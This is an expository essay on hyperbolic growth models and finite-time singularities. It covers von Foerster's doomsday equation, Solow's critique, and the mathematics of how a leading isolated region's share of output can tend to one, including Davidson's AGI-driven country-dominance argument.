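# Finite-time divergence between regions in hyperbolic growth models

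## Growth that speeds up with size, and what a finite-time singularity means

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of whatever is growing. Demographers and physicists have used it to describe world population over long stretches of the past, and growth researchers have used it for world output. Mathematically, a quantity that grows this way reaches infinity on a particular date, which we can calculate in advance. If two separate economies, such as two countries or blocs, both grow this way, can the one that starts slightly ahead end up with nearly all of their combined output through growth alone, without taking anything from the other?

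Ordinary experience suggests that a small economic lead can't grow into a proportionally large one. If two countries both grow at 3% a year and one starts 10% larger, it will still be 10% larger a century later, when both are about twenty times richer. But if a larger economy grows faster because it is larger, its lead may widen. This section defines that kind of growth and considers how plausible it is.

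### From constant growth to hyperbolic growth

Output, Y, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, usually measured by gross domestic product. Y' is the speed at which output is changing. The growth rate, g = Y'/Y, is that speed as a proportion of output. An economy producing 100 units and adding 3 units a year has a growth rate of 3%.

When the growth rate g is constant, output Y grows exponentially. It satisfies Y' = gY, so Y(t) = Y0 e^(gt), where Y0 is initial output and t is time in years. Output doubles every 0.693/g years, or about every 23 years at 3% growth, and is finite at every date.

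Growth is hyperbolic when g rises as a power of the level:

g = kY^β, and therefore Y' = kY^(1+β), with β above 0.

The feedback exponent β measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the level of output, while the constant k only sets the scale. With β = 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. With β = 0.5, doubling output raises the growth rate by about 41%. With β = 0, there is no feedback and growth is exponential.

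The equation has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines. Divide both sides by Y^(1+β), so that everything involving Y is on the left:

Y^(−1−β) Y' = k

The left side is the derivative of −Y^(−β)/β. Multiplying through by −β shows that Y^(−β) falls at the constant speed βk, so that

Y^(−β) = Y0^(−β) − βkt

To remove k, use the fact that the initial growth rate g0 equals kY0^β, which means k = g0Y0^(−β). Put that in and take out the common factor:

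Y^(−β) = Y0^(−β) (1 − βg0t)

Raising both sides to the power −1/β gives the path of output:

Y(t) = Y0 (1 − βg0t)^(−1/β)

The bracket starts at 1 and shrinks at a steady pace. Because its exponent is negative, output grows as the bracket shrinks, and when the bracket reaches zero output is infinite. That happens at the blow-up date

T = 1/(βg0)

and the event itself is called a finite-time singularity. Starting from 3% growth, T is about 33 years with β = 1 and about 67 years with β = 0.5. As β gets closer to zero, T recedes without limit and the formula turns into the exponential one.

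The growth rate at time t is g0/(1 − t/T), or 1/(β(T − t)), so it depends only on β and the time left until the blow-up date T. With β = 1, an economy ten years from T is growing at 10% a year, and one that is a year away is growing at 100%.

Each doubling takes the same fraction of the time remaining before the singularity, 1 − 2^(−β). For β = 1 the fraction is half, and the first four doublings take 16.7, 8.3, 4.2 and 2.1 years. For β = 0.5 it is about 29%, and they take 19.5, 13.8, 9.8 and 6.9 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time for the same reason that a half plus a quarter plus an eighth, and so on, never adds up to more than one. For three economies that all start at 3% growth, the table gives the year in which output reaches each multiple of its starting value and the growth rate at that moment.

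| Output, as a multiple of the start | Exponential (β = 0) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 23.1 (3%) | year 19.5 (4.2%) | year 16.7 (6%) |
| 4 | year 46.2 (3%) | year 33.3 (6%) | year 25.0 (12%) |
| 8 | year 69.3 (3%) | year 43.1 (8.5%) | year 29.2 (24%) |
| 16 | year 92.4 (3%) | year 50.0 (12%) | year 31.3 (48%) |
| 32 | year 115.5 (3%) | year 54.9 (17%) | year 32.3 (96%) |

For the first fifteen years or so, the three columns would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, because nearly all the difference between them appears at the end.

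### Why nobody should expect the infinity

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. On the β = 1 path, output after ten doublings is about a thousand times its starting level and the singularity is twelve days away. Everything, including the factories, must then double again in the next six days. Well before that stage, something the equation leaves out, such as the time it takes to build things, will be limiting growth. The equation Y' = kY^(1+β) makes growth depend only on the current level of output, and the singularity marks the point by which other influences must matter.

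A derivation of the hyperbola in *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) makes the same point from inside the mathematics. It starts from a population whose growth per head is multiplied by e^x, where x is the strength of the feedback times the size of the population. It then replaces e^x with 1 + x, a good approximation as long as x is small, and solving the simplified equation yields a finite-time singularity. But near the singular date the population is large, so x is no longer small, and the approximation has failed before the date arrives. (This doesn't show that growth must slow down. The true e^x is larger than 1 + x, so the discarded terms push growth up. Whatever brings it down has to come from outside the equation.)

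Physicists tend to interpret a singularity in a fitted curve as a sign of a change of regime. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette locate a singularity in both population and economic output at 2052, give or take ten years. They interpret it as an abrupt transition to a different pattern of growth, which they suspect has already begun.

### The doomsday equation

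The most famous finite-time singularity comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that the curve went to infinity late in 2026. The article's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November, which has now passed.

Biologists usually assume that as a population grows, food runs short and predators gather, so growth slows until numbers settle at some ceiling. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this might be wrong for creatures that can talk to each other. People form coalitions, and a bigger coalition may be better at dealing with nature, so the growth rate might rise with population. They wrote the growth rate as a constant times N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a number to be estimated (a different k from the one above). This is the hyperbolic equation with β = 1/k.

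They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted the curve by least squares. The estimate of k was 0.990, with an error of 0.009, which makes β almost exactly 1. The blow-up date was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The curve missed the historical estimates by about 7% on average, which is small for data of that quality. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the choice of 13 November was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

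Some of the article is playful. According to its calculations, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon could have done so to within 30. Run backwards, the curve puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far longer ago than any estimate of the age of the universe. The article explains that inconsistencies should be expected at very low numbers, where the assumption that people can communicate loses its meaning. The same reasoning applies at the other end of the curve, and the article's subtitle limits the prediction to the case where population "grows as it has grown".

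The formula gives about 131 billion people for 2025, according to NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026). *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the actual number at around 8.3 billion. By the spring of 2025 the equation required the population to double in nine months, the length of one pregnancy.

Published dates for when the real population left the curve range over about thirty years. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to the 1960s, within a few years of the article. Johansen and Sornette put the peak of the population growth rate in 1970. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says population began to fall behind the forecast in about 1993.

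These answers are compatible because the first two concern the growth rate and the third concerns the total. For 1970 the formula gives 3.3 billion people, while the actual population was about 3.7 billion. Because of this lead, the growth rate could stop rising and then fall for more than twenty years before the total dropped below the forecast. Someone comparing the forecast with the actual population in 1985 would have thought it fairly accurate, even though the mechanism behind it had been failing for a long time.

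The prediction failed because people had fewer children. The number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to the United Nations figures in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), and the UN now expects a population of 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed avoiding doomsday by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and MacEachern notes that it is now slightly below half that level.

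World output has a similar history, with a different exponent. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* reports that from the year 1 to 1973 world GDP followed a "quadratic" hyperbola (β = 0.5 in the notation used here), in which output varies as one over the square of the time left before the singularity. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a related curve that fits world output back to 10,000 BCE and goes to infinity by 2047. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But in the richest economies, output per person has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year since 1900.

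For most of history, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Davidson attributes the break to richer people having fewer children from about 1880, which ended this feedback loop. On this account, the feedback exponent measures the strength of a particular causal chain, and it can drop to zero when one link fails.

### Solow's objection

Robert Solow, one of the founders of modern growth theory, took an infinity at a finite date as a reason to reject the assumptions that produce it. He was criticizing a family of growth models from the 1980s, not hyperbolic growth in general. Earlier models had assumed diminishing returns to capital, under which each extra machine adds less output than the last. The new models assumed constant returns, so that an economy could grow for ever by investing. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, argued that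 this works only if returns are exactly constant. If they are slightly lower, investment cannot sustain growth, and if they are slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time.

Solow showed the second half with a simple model. Let K be the stock of capital, let output be K^(1+h), and let the economy invest a fraction s of its output. Capital then grows according to K' = sK^(1+h), which is the hyperbolic equation with h in place of β. Solow took h = 0.05, so that 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output, a departure from constant returns that he thought might be too small to detect. The time until blow-up is the ratio of capital to annual output, divided by s times h. With a ratio of one and s = 0.1, Germany or France would reach infinite output in about 200 years, since 1/(0.1 × 0.05) = 200.

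The arithmetic is right, but the date depends heavily on the capital-output ratio of one, which Solow calls conservative even though it brings the date nearer. An economy that invests a tenth of its output and has capital worth only one year's output is adding 10% to its capital every year, much faster than Germany or France was growing. With g0 = 10% and β = 0.05, T = 1/(βg0) gives the same 200 years. A ratio of about three, which is closer to what economists usually find for rich countries, lowers the initial growth of capital to 3.3% a year and moves the date out to 600 years.

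His objection to these models still holds after this correction, because it depends on how close to constant the returns would have to be to avoid an early blow-up. To delay the blow-up by a million years, h would have to be 0.00001, or 0.00003 with the larger ratio, and no data could distinguish either number from zero. He concluded that a theory that needs returns to be constant with that precision is relying on luck.

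Solow also gave a general test for which models blow up. The time an economy takes to add one more unit of capital is one divided by its rate of investment. If the sum of these times, from today's capital stock to infinity, is finite, capital reaches infinity at a finite date. Otherwise it never does. Accelerating growth does not guarantee a finite sum. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of capital, for example, growth speeds up for ever but there is no blow-up date. The power law g = kY^β gives a finite sum for any β above zero, so the singularity is unavoidable in hyperbolic models and Solow's complaint applies to all of them.

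### Acceleration for a limited time

Solow was judging theories of permanent growth, and such a theory fails if a tiny change in an assumption sends output to infinity. A hyperbolic equation can still be right about the next few decades, and using it for that period makes no claim about what happens at T. Solow himself says the calculation behind his 200 years should "never be taken literally". With feedback as weak as his, hyperbolic growth also differs little from exponential growth over a few decades. If growth starts at 3% and β = 0.05, output rises 4.8-fold in fifty years, compared with 4.5-fold under exponential growth, and the blow-up date is more than six centuries away.

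World population is the best evidence that such stretches exist. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refitted the curve to modern data by plotting 1/population against time. Under hyperbolic growth with β = 1, this plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the blow-up date. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. Before 1700 growth was much slower and followed a different curve, so the hyperbola covers about three centuries, rather than the twenty that von Foerster and colleagues had thought. Over those three centuries the population rose roughly tenfold. After 2000 the points bend away from the line and never reach zero.

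Yakovenko replaces the straight line with one that curves off near the end, which removes the infinity and keeps the earlier fit. A single formula can therefore produce both a hyperbolic stretch and a finite outcome. His forecast is less reliable. It has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030, but the current count is already 8.3 billion (he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's). The UN also expects growth to continue for decades after 2030.

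The reply works, but if the equation holds only for a while, one needs to know for how long, and that cannot be worked out from the equation. Von Foerster and colleagues had nearly two thousand years of population data and a close fit, yet the growth rate peaked within about a decade of publication, and nothing in the curve indicated that it would. It would have helped them to know why growth had accelerated and whether that cause was about to stop working. The same knowledge would help anyone who proposes a hyperbolic future, such as one in which AI systems do the research.

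Growth can become explosive even if an economy follows a hyperbolic path for only a limited time. Davidson defines explosive growth as output growing by more than 30% a year, which is a finite rate. On any hyperbolic path that starts at 3%, growth reaches 30% when nine-tenths of the time to T has passed. With β = 1, that is year 30, when output is ten times its starting level. World population grew by about the same multiple between 1700 and 2000. With β = 0.5, growth reaches 30% in year 60, when output is a hundred times its starting level. With weaker feedback, growth takes much longer to become explosive, so there is more time for something to interrupt it.

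## Two isolated regions: why the leader's share tends to one

Suppose two regions grow hyperbolically with the same constant k and feedback exponent β. They don't trade, nobody moves between them, and neither copies the other's technology. One region, the leader, starts with more output than the other, the follower. Each region's growth rate depends only on its own output and rises with it, so the leader grows faster from the start, and the added output speeds up its growth further.

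The gap therefore widens, but that doesn't prove that the leader's share tends to one. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's could rise forever without passing three, and the leader would then have at most 75% of the total. The stronger claim is that the leader's share tends to one by a date we can calculate, while the follower's output is still finite.

### A difference that never changes

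Let Y_L be the leader's output and Y_F the follower's. In hyperbolic growth, Y^(−β) falls at the constant speed βk, however large the economy is. The regions share β and k, so Y_L^(−β) and Y_F^(−β) fall at the same speed, and the difference between them,

Y_F^(−β) − Y_L^(−β)

never changes. It is positive, because with a negative exponent the smaller output has the larger value. Both quantities are on their way to zero, where output becomes infinite, and the leader's gets there first. At that moment the follower's still equals the original difference, so the follower's output is finite.

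The same fact gives the output ratio, Q = Y_L/Y_F. Multiply the difference by Y_L^β and it becomes Q^β − 1. Since the difference is constant, Q^β − 1 must grow in proportion to Y_L^β. With Q0 and Y_L0 as the starting values,

Q^β = 1 + (Q0^β − 1)(Y_L/Y_L0)^β

The leader's share of combined output is Q/(1 + Q). As Y_L goes to infinity at the leader's blow-up date, so does Q, and the share tends to one.

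This formula contains neither k nor the date, so the ratio depends on the factor by which the leader's output has grown, not on how long that took. If something stops the process when the leader's output has grown a hundredfold, the formula still gives the ratio at that point. With β = 1, the leader's proportional lead, Q − 1, grows by the same factor as its output, so a 10% lead becomes a 100% lead after tenfold growth.

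To find the follower's output at the leader's blow-up date, set Y_L^(−β) to zero in the constant difference:

Y_F = Y_F0 (1 − Q0^(−β))^(−1/β)

With β = 1, the follower's output when the leader's diverges is Q0/(Q0 − 1) times its starting level. A follower that starts at half the leader's size (Q0 = 2) has doubled by then. If Q0 = 1.1 it has grown 11-fold, and if Q0 = 1.01 it has grown 101-fold. In each case the follower's share of total output still tends to zero, because its output is finite while the leader's grows without bound.

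The table follows two regions with β = 1. The leader starts 10% larger and grows at 3% a year.

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Leader's output (start = 1) | Follower's output (start = 1) | Output ratio Q | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% |
| 16.7 | 6% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 54.5% |
| 30.0 | 30% | 10 | 5.5 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 33.0 | 300% | 100 | 10 | 11 | 91.7% |
| 33.3 | 3,000% | 1,000 | 10.9 | 101 | 99.0% |

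The leader's share rises slowly from 52% to 67% over thirty years, and nearly all of the remaining increase comes in the final three years. The follower also grows extremely fast by historical standards. In the last row, it is growing at about 30% a year, roughly the threshold in Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

We can also treat the two regions as following the same curve at different times. In this example the leader's blow-up date is year 33.3 and the follower's is year 36.7, so the follower's output always equals the leader's output 3.3 years earlier. The output ratio at any moment is therefore the factor by which the leader has grown over the last 3.3 years. This factor would be constant under exponential growth, but it rises without limit under hyperbolic growth because the growth rate does.

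This gives a general test for models that aren't exactly hyperbolic. If two isolated regions follow the same accelerating curve, the leader's share tends to one when the growth rate rises without limit, and to a limit below one when the growth rate has a ceiling. The growth rate doesn't have to become infinite at a finite date. If it rises with the logarithm of output, for example, the leader's share still tends to one but never reaches it.

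### Positive, zero and negative feedback

With β = 0, both regions grow at the constant rate k and the output ratio stays where it started.

When β is negative, growth slows as an economy gets bigger, so the follower grows faster than the leader. The formula for Q still holds, but the term (Y_L/Y_L0)^β now shrinks toward zero as the leader grows, so Q tends to one.

In *The monetary growth order* (2012), the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry propose that interest on money should work this way, so that large fortunes grow proportionally more slowly than small ones. They write the growth rate of a sum c as ic^p, where i is the interest rate and p equals 1 + β. At an interest rate of 5% with p = 0.95, one euro grows 87-fold in a century and a billion euros grow 5.5-fold. Ordinary compound interest would multiply both by 148. The ratio between the two fortunes falls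 from a billion to about 63 million over the century. It is moving toward one, but with feedback this weak it takes far longer than a century to get close, and the absolute gap keeps growing.

The sign of β also determines whether a small gap between two regions grows or shrinks. Regions with exactly equal output stay equal whatever β is, but no two economies are exactly equal. A small percentage gap changes in proportion to Y^β. With β = 1, a 1% gap becomes 2% when output doubles. With β = 0.5 it becomes 1.4%, with β = 0 it stays at 1%, and with β below 0 it shrinks.

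Suppose one of two identical regions loses 1% of its output in a bad year. Under exponential growth, it stays 1% behind permanently. With β = 1, the leader is 10% ahead by the time it has grown tenfold and twice as large as the other region by the time it has grown a hundredfold, even without any further shocks. Equality is unstable when β is positive, so an accident can determine which region ends up with nearly all the output.

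### When the regions differ in more than size

Real regions differ in other ways too. One may invest more of its output or have more productive researchers, so it would grow faster than the other at the same level of output. In the equation, that region has a larger k.

Each region's blow-up date is T = 1/(βg0), so if β is the same in both, the region with the higher initial growth rate gets there first. Size matters only through its effect on that growth rate. In fact the growth rate follows an equation of its own. Since g = kY^β, it rises at the proportional rate βg, so

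g' = βg²

and neither output nor k appears. If a region starts with the higher growth rate, it keeps the higher growth rate at every later date.

So a smaller region can overtake a larger one. Let the larger region start with an output of 100 and grow at 3% a year, and the smaller with an output of 50 and grow at 4%, with β = 1. Both produce 250 in year 20. The smaller region reaches its blow-up date in year 25, when the larger one has only quadrupled, to 400. (If their initial growth rates were equal, they would blow up on the same date and the ratio of their outputs would never change.)

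To overtake, the smaller region's k must exceed the larger region's by a factor of more than Q^β. If the smaller region is half the size, it needs more than twice the larger region's k when β = 1, and more than 1.41 times when β = 0.5. The required factor grows as the gap widens, so a follower that intends to catch up by doing better research has to do it early. In the table above, the follower could overtake by raising its k by a little over 10% at the start. If it waited until year 30, it would have to more than double its k, and if it waited until year 33, it would have to multiply its k by more than eleven.

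When β is 0, growth is exponential, and the region with the higher k grows ever larger relative to the other, whatever their starting sizes, but slowly. If two equal regions grow at 3% and 4% a year, the faster one needs about 460 years to become a hundred times larger. For a given β below 0, the ratio of their sizes settles at a level that depends only on the two values of k.

| Feedback exponent | Same k in both regions | Different k |
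|---|---|---|
| β above 0 | Output ratio goes to infinity by the leader's blow-up date | The region with the higher initial growth rate ends up with nearly everything |
| β = 0 | Ratio never changes | The region with the higher k pulls away, with no final date |
| β below 0 | Ratio tends to one | Ratio settles at a level that depends on k, wherever it started |

### Davidson's Superexponential Growth Argument

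Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 study of explosive growth, applies this reasoning to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Davidson asks whether a country that leads in AI could get one just by growing, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. His argument has four premises:

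1. After the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that automates both cognitive work and physical labor), growth gets faster and faster.
2. Countries don't trade and don't learn each other's technology.
3. All countries follow the same growth equation and differ only in their starting output.
4. Growth keeps accelerating until output doubles every couple of years.

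He concludes that the country that starts with the largest economy will eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

AGI could accelerate growth by turning labor into something that output can buy. An economy could then invest its output in more labor, which would produce more output to invest. Davidson thinks this feedback loop, together with the ones that economies already have, would make growth accelerate continuously. He also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly, so the rest of the argument depends on a controversial premise.

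For the growth equation he uses

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

which is the hyperbolic path with β = 1. He plots it for the United States, China and the United Kingdom over a hundred years, next to a plot of ordinary exponential growth. In the exponential plot the three economies keep their proportions and end up at roughly 150, 110 and 25 trillion dollars. In the hyperbolic plot the American and Chinese curves shoot up past 1,000 trillion while the British curve stays nearly flat.

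The formula for the follower explains the British curve. Davidson puts the American economy at eight times the size of the British one, and with Q0 = 8 the follower's output has grown by only a seventh when the leader's becomes infinite. The American economy is only about 1.4 times as large as China's in his exponential plot, so China's output has not quite quadrupled by the American blow-up date. The Chinese curve can pass 1,000 trillion only after the American one has gone to infinity.

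The premise about doubling times comes from asking how fast growth must get for the argument to work at finite levels of output. A follower that trails by ten years will be a hundredth of the leader's size once the leader grows a hundredfold in ten years, or doubles about every year and a half. Davidson finds this plausible because he thinks that, at the limit of technology, cognitive labor and physical infrastructure could both double in a matter of weeks. Growth has to accelerate for long enough for the leader to reach the year-and-a-half doubling time, but not forever.

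The result depends as much on the premise that all countries follow the same equation as on the absence of trade, though Davidson spends less time on it. If k differs between countries, a smaller country whose AI systems did better research, or that reinvested more of its output, could start with the higher growth rate and end up with nearly all of the output. AGI would probably not arrive everywhere at the same time, so the country that got it first would have a higher k for a while, even if it were smaller.

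Davidson calls the post speculative and the two-country picture unrealistic in many respects. He also argues that with trade, a leader would need more than half of world output to pull away, and that followers might keep up by copying. Still, he considers the basic argument fairly strong, and its conclusion follows mathematically from its premises.

### Romer's large countries that always grow faster

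Economists had described a similar divergence decades earlier. Paul Romer's *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986) models growth as the result of investment in knowledge. He assumed that knowledge has increasing returns for society as a whole, so each addition to the stock is worth more than the last. A firm can't keep its discoveries entirely to itself, so other firms also benefit. In one of his examples, the growth rate rises with the stock of knowledge, just as it rises with output in hyperbolic growth.

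He then imagines several countries, each a closed economy of this type, with knowledge spreading only within national borders. The smaller country always grows more slowly than the larger one, so the ratio of the larger country's consumption to the smaller's keeps rising, and the absolute gap goes to infinity. Even if the countries begin with the same stock of knowledge, small disturbances can make them permanently unequal.

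Romer's model is almost the same as the two-region model, except that its growth rate has a ceiling. He assumes that research has sharply diminishing returns at any given moment, so knowledge can't grow faster than some maximum rate however much a country invests. His example is that spending less than 1% of national output on nuclear fusion for twenty years might produce a usable technology, but no amount of spending would produce one by next year. The ceiling also prevents consumption from growing so fast that the total welfare the model is supposed to maximize would be infinite.

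If the growth rate has a ceiling, there is no finite-time singularity, and the leader's share doesn't tend to one. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's keeps rising, as Romer says, but toward a limit. Suppose output growth tops out at 5% a year and the follower is twenty years behind on the same path. The leader can never be more than 2.7 times as large, because that is how much an economy grows in twenty years at 5%, and its share can never pass 73%. For one region to end up with nearly all output, growth has to become very fast as well as always being faster in larger economies, so anyone who finds the fusion example convincing has a reason to doubt Davidson's fourth premise.

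Romer also allows knowledge to cross borders with reduced force and lets capital move freely. An unequal outcome is still possible. The smaller country may grow more slowly or even shrink as its capital and skilled people leave for the larger one. This can happen to two countries that start out identical, if everyone is convinced that one of them is going to be the slow one. (He warns against taking this version too literally.)

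His evidence for accelerating growth comes from Angus Maddison's estimates of output per hour worked in whichever country was the most productive at the time. Output per hour fell very slightly in the Netherlands between 1700 and 1785. It then grew by 0.5% a year in the United Kingdom from 1785 to 1820 and by 1.4% a year from 1820 to 1890, and by 2.3% a year in the United States from 1890 to 1979. The pattern fits accelerating growth, but the leading country changed twice, which can't happen between isolated regions with the same k. Either the new leaders had a higher k or they weren't isolated. The figures are also weaker evidence for divergence than for acceleration because they measure productivity, while the two-region model is about total output, and the Netherlands was never a large economy.

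Romer's evidence on whether countries diverge is more ambiguous. He cites work by Erich Streissler, which found that incomes per person converged between 1950 and 1974 among countries that were rich in 1974, but not among those that were already fairly well off in 1950. The 1974 group includes Japan, which had caught up, and leaves out countries such as Argentina and Venezuela, which hadn't, so choosing countries by their final income makes incomes appear to converge when there may be no general convergence. But β = 0 would produce a spread that neither shrinks nor widens, so the evidence counts against convergence without supporting hyperbolic divergence.

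### Krugman's head start through trade

Paul Krugman (1981), in *Trade, accumulation, and uneven development*, reached a similar result through a different mechanism. His two regions are identical except that one begins with slightly more industrial capital. Industry becomes more efficient as a region accumulates capital, so the region with the head start can produce manufactured goods more cheaply. It earns higher profits and invests more, so its advantage grows. Eventually its exports drive the other region's industry out of business.

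In Krugman's model, as in the hyperbolic model, equality between the regions is unstable and a small lead grows. But there the lead grows because the regions trade, and the follower loses its industry to cheaper imports. An isolated follower in the hyperbolic model loses nothing and only grows more slowly than the leader. Krugman's process also ends, with one region industrial, the other agricultural, and output still finite. His model therefore supports the idea that increasing returns can magnify a small lead, but not the idea that isolation causes this.

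### Eigen and Schuster's self-copying molecules

The model mathematically closest to the two-region model comes from the study of the origin of life. Eigen and Schuster open *Emergence of the Hypercycle* (1979) by asking why there are millions of species but only one genetic code, which nearly all of them share. They ask a similar question about chirality, the left- or right-handedness of biological molecules, because life uses only one of the two possible forms.

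Their answer involves hypercycles, which are rings of self-copying molecules in which each kind helps the next copy itself and the last helps the first. Molecules that copy themselves without help grow exponentially in number. When copying requires two molecules to meet, the rate of meetings rises with the square of the concentration, so growth is hyperbolic with β = 1.

Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, give the equation for several hypercycles in competition:

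C_l' = q_l C_l² − C_l φ/C

Here C_l is the concentration of hypercycle l, q_l is its efficiency, C is the total concentration of all hypercycles, and φ is the dilution rate, which adjusts to hold C constant. Without the dilution term, this is the two-region model with β = 1 and q in place of k. Dilution removes the same proportion of every hypercycle, so it has no effect on the ratio between any two of them. That ratio moves in the same direction as the output ratio of two isolated regions.

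The outcome depends on the initial growth rate, which is efficiency multiplied by starting concentration. If two kinds of molecule are equally efficient, the more common one wins. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry point out that left- and right-handed versions of the same molecule are equally efficient, since they are chemically identical apart from being mirror images. On this account, life may use just one form because that form happened to be slightly more common at the right time. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) extends the rule to any number of competitors and to any exponent that makes growth faster than exponential. It calls the result "survival of the first", in contrast to survival of the fittest under exponential growth and survival of everyone under slower growth.

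Hyperbolic growth also explains why there would be only one genetic code. If the established molecule is a thousand times as common as a newcomer, the newcomer must be more than a thousand times as efficient to displace it. Under exponential growth any advantage would be enough, however rare the newcomer was, so new species can keep replacing old ones. Szostak and colleagues call the hyperbolic case "once-for-ever" selection. They note that no one has demonstrated a hypercycle experimentally, so the theory is better evidence of what hyperbolic growth implies than of how life began.

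The chemical model differs from the growth model in two ways that matter for economies. Its total stays constant, so nothing becomes infinite, and the winner's share approaches one gradually with no final date. Its constant dilution also removes the losers altogether, whereas a follower region's output never falls. The follower may end up with less than 1% of combined output, but with a 1% initial gap and β = 1, its own output grows a hundredfold before the leader's becomes infinite.

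## How large a head start is needed

On an unlimited hyperbolic path, any lead is enough for the leader to dominate eventually. Suppose the leader starts one part in a million ahead, with β = 1 and 3% initial growth. It reaches 99% of combined output about eleven seconds before its blow-up date, when its output has grown 98-million-fold. No real economy will follow the equation that far, so the effect of a head start depends on how much growth remains. It is therefore more useful to ask how much growth a given lead needs to become dominance.

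### Growth needed to reach 99%

The leader has 99% of the total when the output ratio Q is 99. Let M be the multiple by which the leader's output has grown since the start. The two-region formula is then Q^β = 1 + (Q0^β − 1)M^β, and setting Q to 99 gives

M = [(99^β − 1)/(Q0^β − 1)]^(1/β)

With β = 1 this is just 98/(Q0 − 1). A leader that starts 10% ahead must grow 980-fold, or about ten doublings.

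| Leader's initial output, relative to the follower's (Q0) | Growth needed, β = 1 | Growth needed, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 9,800-fold (13.3 doublings) | 3.2 million-fold (21.6 doublings) |
| 1.1 | 980-fold (9.9) | 33,600-fold (15.0) |
| 1.5 | 196-fold (7.6) | 1,590-fold (10.6) |
| 2 | 98-fold (6.6) | 467-fold (8.9) |
| 8 | 14-fold (3.8) | 24-fold (4.6) |

The last row roughly represents the American economy against the British one, using Davidson's ratio. The strength of the feedback makes little difference for a lead that large. It matters much more for small leads, because a lead ten times smaller needs ten times as much growth when β = 1 and about a hundred times as much when β = 0.5.

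With very weak feedback, the leader's share still tends to one in the equation, but only after more growth than any economy could achieve. Solow's example of returns slightly above constant had β = 0.05. With that exponent, a leader that starts 10% ahead needs its output to grow more than 10^34-fold to reach 99% of combined output.

Weaker feedback helps the leader in one way, which is that it can reach a 99% share without growing as fast, although its output must grow more in total. Starting from 3% growth and a 10% lead, a leader with β = 1 is growing at about 2,900% a year when it reaches 99%, compared with about 550% a year with β = 0.5. Doubts that an economy can double every week therefore apply most to the β = 1 column, and doubts that output can grow 30,000-fold apply most to the β = 0.5 column.

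A 99% share is also a demanding threshold. A 90% share requires an output ratio of only 9, and a leader with a 10% lead and β = 1 reaches it after growing 80-fold, compared with 980-fold for 99%. With β = 0.5, the leader must grow about 1,700-fold to reach 90% and about 33,600-fold to reach 99%.

### If growth stops first

Now suppose that both regions have the same ceiling on output, because technology has gone as far as it can and there is no more land or energy to use. The leader's share peaks when the leader reaches the ceiling. The table gives that peak for ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 times the leader's initial output.

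| Initial lead and feedback | 10-fold ceiling | 100-fold ceiling | 1,000-fold ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q0 = 1.01, β = 1 | 52% | 67% | 92% |
| Q0 = 1.1, β = 1 | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| Q0 = 2, β = 1 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Q0 = 1.01, β = 0.5 | 51% | 52% | 57% |
| Q0 = 1.1, β = 0.5 | 57% | 69% | 87% |
| Q0 = 2, β = 0.5 | 84% | 96% | 99.5% |

The upper three rows repeat the same figures, shifted by one column, because with β = 1 only the product of the proportional lead and the growth multiple matters. A 1% lead with a 1,000-fold ceiling gives exactly the same result as a 10% lead with a 100-fold ceiling. With β = 0.5, a 1% lead barely matters even if output can grow a thousandfold.

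These peaks apply if the leader's growth doesn't slow before it reaches the ceiling. A real limit would probably slow the leader as it got closer, which would lower the peak somewhat. The peak is also lower if the lead appears later. If a region pulls 10% ahead only after both have grown tenfold, it can grow another 100-fold before reaching a 1,000-fold ceiling, so with β = 1 its share peaks at 92% instead of 99%.

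A ceiling on output also makes the lead temporary. The leader stops growing when it reaches the ceiling, but the follower continues along the same path, a fixed number of years behind. It reaches the ceiling that many years later, and the two regions are then equal. Isolation doesn't prevent this, because the follower's growth never depended on the leader.

In the example with β = 1, a 10% lead, 3% initial growth and a 1,000-fold ceiling, the leader hits the ceiling in year 33.3 and the follower in year 36.6. Between those dates, the leader has more than 99% of combined output for about three and a half weeks, and more than 90% for about three years. Then the follower's growth becomes explosive, and the leader's share falls from 90% to half in about three months.

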